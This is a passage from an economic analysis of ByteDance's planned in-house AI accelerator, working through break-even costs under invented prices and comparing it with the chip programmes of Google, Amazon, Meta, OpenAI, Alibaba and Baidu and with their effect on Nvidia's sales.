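| 80% | $8,750 | 192,000 | $410 million gain |
| 70% | $10,000 | 357,000 | $10 million loss |
| 60% | $11,667 | 2,500,000 | $430 million loss |

Below about 58%, the chip never pays for itself, because each unit of work costs more than a bought chip.

Mo and colleagues reported in February that ByteDance planned to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026, rising to as many as 350,000. At these prices, 100,000 chips would recover the cost only if each performed as well as the bought chip, and 350,000 would fall just short if each performed 70% as well. All About Industries' *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung* describes 350,000 as an annual rate. If so, a second year of production would put even the 70% chip well into profit, provided it was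 still worth using by then. The performance shortfall reported in November therefore matters a great deal, but without a measurement, nobody outside ByteDance can say which row of the table applies.

The invented prices are plausible. Five hundred engineers at $250,000 a year would cost $500 million over four years, not counting masks or software licences. The bought chip costs about as much as the RTX PRO 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered. The best accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Replacing one of those would save more per unit of work, but ByteDance's chip would also do a smaller fraction of that accelerator's work.

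Electricity reduces the saving from using a slower chip. If both chips draw 500 watts for four years and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each uses about $1,400 of electricity. If ByteDance's chip has 70% of the bought chip's performance, the electricity for the same work costs $2,000 with ByteDance's chip and $1,400 with the bought one. The saving per unit of work then falls from $2,000 to $1,400, and break-even rises from 357,000 chips to about 510,000. Extra servers and network equipment would raise it further.

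Money ByteDance has already spent should not affect its next decision. If $350 million of the $500 million had already been spent, the company would need to recover only the remaining $150 million, which takes 30,000 chips at full performance. This can justify continuing with a project that would not have been worth starting. But each new generation of the chip brings a new fixed cost, and ByteDance needs enough volume to recover it before that generation is obsolete.

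A company's own chip can also save money by lowering the price of other suppliers' chips. If a supplier responded to ByteDance's accelerator by taking $2,000 off each of 250,000 chips, the $500 million saved would cover the accelerator's whole fixed cost, even if ByteDance never put one in a server. Getting such discounts was part of the project's original purpose, according to 晚点. The tactic works less well on Nvidia now, because ByteDance's main difficulty is getting Nvidia's chips at all.

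### SeedChip's share of ByteDance's spending

At the hypothetical cost of $7,000 each, 350,000 chips would total about $2.5 billion, or 3.5% of the $70 billion in capital spending that ByteDance was considering for 2026. The initial target of 100,000 chips would be 1%.

In-house chips would make up a larger share of ByteDance's spending on chips alone. ActuIA's *ByteDance Prepares Its Own Arm and RISC-V CPUs* reports that the company's initial plan for 2026 set aside 85 billion yuan for AI chips, or about $12.5 billion at the article's exchange rate. The in-house chips would account for a fifth of that budget at 350,000 units and about 6% at 100,000. ByteDance has since raised its spending plans, so their share of its current chip budget is probably lower. ByteDance would still buy most of its accelerators from other companies if it made its own chip in these quantities.

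ByteDance has enough work to fill its own chips. According to Volcano Engine figures cited by ActuIA, Doubao handled 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, double the number three months earlier. At the H20's best rate in the earlier example, that traffic would occupy about 188,000 chips, up from 78,000 in December 2025. The harder problem is making enough good chips and persuading ByteDance's product teams to use them.

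Wang's figure for substrates, 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year by 2030, implies a much larger programme. That amount, for one component, is six times the hypothetical cost of 350,000 complete chips. If the figure is even roughly right, ByteDance must expect to need substrates for millions of chips a year, whether it designs them itself or other companies design them for it.

### When the better chip is not for sale

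The example so far assumes that ByteDance can buy Nvidia's chip. When it can't, the $12,000 price is irrelevant, and ByteDance should compare its own chip with the next best way of getting the work done.

If the only alternative is a Chinese accelerator that costs $9,000 and does half as much work as the Nvidia chip, matching one Nvidia chip costs $18,000. ByteDance's chip, which does 70% as much work as Nvidia's, still costs $10,000 for the same output, so it saves $8,000 instead of $2,000. Break-even drops from 357,000 chips to about 89,000, which is below the lowest reported target.

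Export rules may also raise the cost of ByteDance's own chip. ActuIA notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all relied on TSMC's best processes, and that a less advanced foundry such as China's SMIC would mean worse yields and higher costs. If the same 70% chip cost $10,000 to make at a Chinese foundry, a unit of work would cost about $14,300, so the chip could never pay for itself while Nvidia's was available at $12,000. Against the Chinese alternative, it would break even at about 192,000 chips.

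If ByteDance has no alternative, the chip's cost should be compared with the profit ByteDance would lose by not doing the work. If a unit of work earns $20,000 before the cost of the chip, ByteDance can justify paying up to $20,000 for the chip. Even the $10,000 chip isn't justified for a unit that earns $8,000, however scarce accelerators are. Free chatbot answers might well earn too little to justify it.

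This reasoning has two weaknesses as an argument for ByteDance's project. First, the company may not be able to make 89,000 chips, because the rules that keep Nvidia's products out of reach also restrict foundries. Second, the alternatives are improving, helped by work such as DeepSeek's on Huawei's Ascend 950. If better software and hardware cut the cost of the Chinese alternative to $12,000 per unit of work, ByteDance would again need to make 357,000 chips to break even. A policy change that let Nvidia sell freely again would have the same effect.

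ActuIA calls the strategy a form of industrial insurance. ByteDance might reasonably accept a loss on its chip in years when it can buy Nvidia's products, so that it has an alternative when it can't. How well this protects ByteDance depends on how reliable the chip's own supply chain is.

### Google's TPU

Google is the best example of a company whose own chip paid off. According to ActuIA, Google decided in 2013 to build the chip, after an internal projection showed that voice search could double the computing power its data centres needed. Google had the first of these chips, called TPUs, in its data centres by 2015 and began renting them to outside customers in 2018.

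By the end of 2025, Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, and its own chips, called TPUs, provided almost 4 million of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts the TPUs' share at around three quarters. The remaining capacity, more than a million H100-equivalents, came largely from Nvidia, so Google remained a very large Nvidia customer even after moving most of its computing to its own chip.

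These figures measure the chips' capacity, not the work they do. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak 8-bit speed, a method it says is most accurate for training. By this measure an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although the H20 can generate text for a single user faster. The TPUs' share of Google's inference could therefore be higher or lower than three quarters.

Google has since turned the TPU into a product. In October its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said the company had over 100 significant TPU customers and was now placing TPU systems in other companies' data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Outside customers help pay the fixed cost. ByteDance said in 2022 that its chips were not for sale, so it would have to recover the cost from its own services or by renting the chips out through Volcano Engine.

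Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. ByteDance's target of 100,000 chips for a year is an eighth of Broadcom's third-quarter shipments. 龙's *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* (2026) estimates 4.3 million TPUs for the whole of 2026, which looks high because You's figures imply only about 1.3 million for the second and third quarters together.

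### Amazon's Trainium and Graviton

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, introduced its Graviton CPU in 2018 and announced Trainium, its accelerator for training and inference, in 2020. Trainium took about five more years to come into wide use. By early 2026 Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and they ran most of the inference on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, according to Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2025.

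Bedrock is only part of Amazon's AI business. Many of Amazon's cloud customers rent GPUs directly and run their own software on them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied most of the AI computing power Amazon had acquired by the end of 2025.

Amazon (2026) says that Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs. The same work would then cost 23% less, saving about $2,770 on the $12,000 chip in the invented example. Amazon would recover a fixed cost of $500 million after replacing the work of about 180,000 of those chips. With 1.4 million of its own chips, it would have recovered that cost several times over, even if each did only half as much work as a GPU.

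Amazon has an interest in reporting good figures, and it does not name the GPUs in the comparison. Other evidence, also from Amazon, supports the same conclusion. 鲍 reports from Amazon's earnings call that its customers saved over $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by using Graviton and Trainium. Amazon expects Trainium, at full scale, to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to add several percentage points to its operating margin, compared with relying on other companies' chips for inference.

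Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, apparently including Nvidia's, or 100,000 every 16 days.

Amazon's Graviton is a better comparison for ByteDance's CPU. Amazon says that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of its main computing service use Graviton, and that it offers up to 40% better price-performance than x86 processors. The 98% includes customers who use Graviton for any of their work, so it does not show how much of that work has moved. The work that did move came from Intel and AMD processors, not Nvidia's.

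### Meta and OpenAI

Meta's business resembles ByteDance's more than Google's or Amazon's does, because it depends mostly on recommendations and advertising. Its accelerator, MTIA, dates from 2020. Reuters reported in 2023 that in 2022 Meta had abandoned a wide rollout of an in-house inference chip and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. By 2024, Meta was using later versions of MTIA for recommendations.

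Epoch AI says that Meta makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, and that Nvidia supplied most of the computing power Meta had acquired by the end of 2025. Meta also buys from rivals that have been more successful with their own designs. It has committed to using tens of millions of Amazon's Graviton cores, and Parekh's *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026) lists it as a customer for Google's TPU. Meta's experience shows that a chip programme can survive a first failure, but also that the failure can lead a company to return to Nvidia and order more chips than before.

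OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is too new to have a useful record. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, beginning in the second half of 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Amazon, and Parekh writes that it now plans to buy TPUs as well. Nvidia could therefore lose part of OpenAI's business to other companies' custom chips before it loses any to Jalapeño.

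### Alibaba and Baidu

The two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Baidu, face limits closer to ByteDance's. Alibaba set up its chip subsidiary, T-Head, in 2018 and presented its first AI chip a year later, but it unveiled Zhenwu, for large-scale AI work, only in January 2026. MiniMax uses a Zhenwu chip, the M890, for its M4 model, according to 吕. Baidu announced its Kunlun chip in 2018, began mass production in 2020 and built its cluster of 32,000 chips in 2025.

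So both took about seven years to reach large-scale use, and ByteDance is not clearly behind that pace. 晚点 dates ByteDance's accelerator team to 2019, but ActuIA says the company formed its hardware design team only in 2022, the year Mo and colleagues say serious hiring began. Seven years would end in 2026 or 2029, depending on the starting date.

It is much harder to tell how much of their work these companies have moved to their own chips. Epoch AI's estimates for China combine all customers and count only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, leaving out T-Head and Kunlun. Chinese purchases from Nvidia are also a poor measure of how well in-house chips are doing. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China in 2025, but Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports. Alibaba has its own chip but was still among the companies that placed the very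 large order for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards in 2026.

| Chip | From start to wide use | Share of the owner's work moved | The owner's purchases from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2 years for internal services, starting in 2013 | About three quarters of AI computing capacity by the end of 2025 | Continued on a large scale |
| Amazon Trainium | About 5 years from its announcement in 2020 | Most Bedrock inference, but less than half of total AI capacity | Continued, and supplied most of its capacity |
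| Amazon Graviton | A few years from 2018 | Unknown; almost all large customers use it | Not affected directly, since it replaces x86 CPUs |
| Meta MTIA | About 4 years, for recommendations | A small part | Rose after an early chip failed |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Too early to say | Too early to say | No visible effect yet |
| Alibaba T-Head | About 7 years | Unknown | Still placing orders, within American and Chinese limits |
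| Baidu Kunlun | About 7 years | Unknown | Limited by the same rules |

### A loss for Nvidia or an addition

Nvidia is losing share, and some of these chips now compete for its other customers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Custom chip shipments would grow by 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. Roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power involve TPUs, according to Parekh. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. On this reading, a successful in-house chip first replaces Nvidia's chips within one company and later competes with them for outside customers.

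The same forecast also supports the view that companies are adding custom chips to their GPU purchases rather than replacing them. If the growth rates apply to servers, and every server without custom chips uses GPUs, the custom share rises from about 23.6% in 2025 to 27.8% in 2026, but GPUs still account for 54% of the additional servers. No American company with its own accelerator appears to have stopped buying from Nvidia.

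Nvidia's customers can build more and more of their own chips for years without reducing its sales, because the market is growing so quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If a supplier's share of such a market fell from 70% to 50% in a year, the computing power it sold would still rise by almost 80%. Its share would have to fall below 28% for its sales to shrink. But the effect of customers' own chips may appear quickly when spending slows. If the market grew by only 20%, a drop from 70% to 58% would be enough to stop the supplier's growth. Investors already have reason to wonder when spending will slow, since Amazon's investments exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion in the year to September.

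Whether an in-house chip replaces a GPU or adds to it also depends on what is scarce. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship significantly more chips but was unsure whether customers could deploy them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). A rack of TPUs takes the place of a rack of GPUs when data-centre space or electricity is the limit, but a company short of chips will install its own as well as every GPU it can get.

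In China, the supply of chips limits ByteDance's computing power, so a working in-house chip would mostly add capacity the company could not otherwise have bought. Nvidia would lose little at first, because it has already lost most of those sales. It would lose more if it were later allowed to sell freely in China but ByteDance had by then moved its inference to a cheaper chip.
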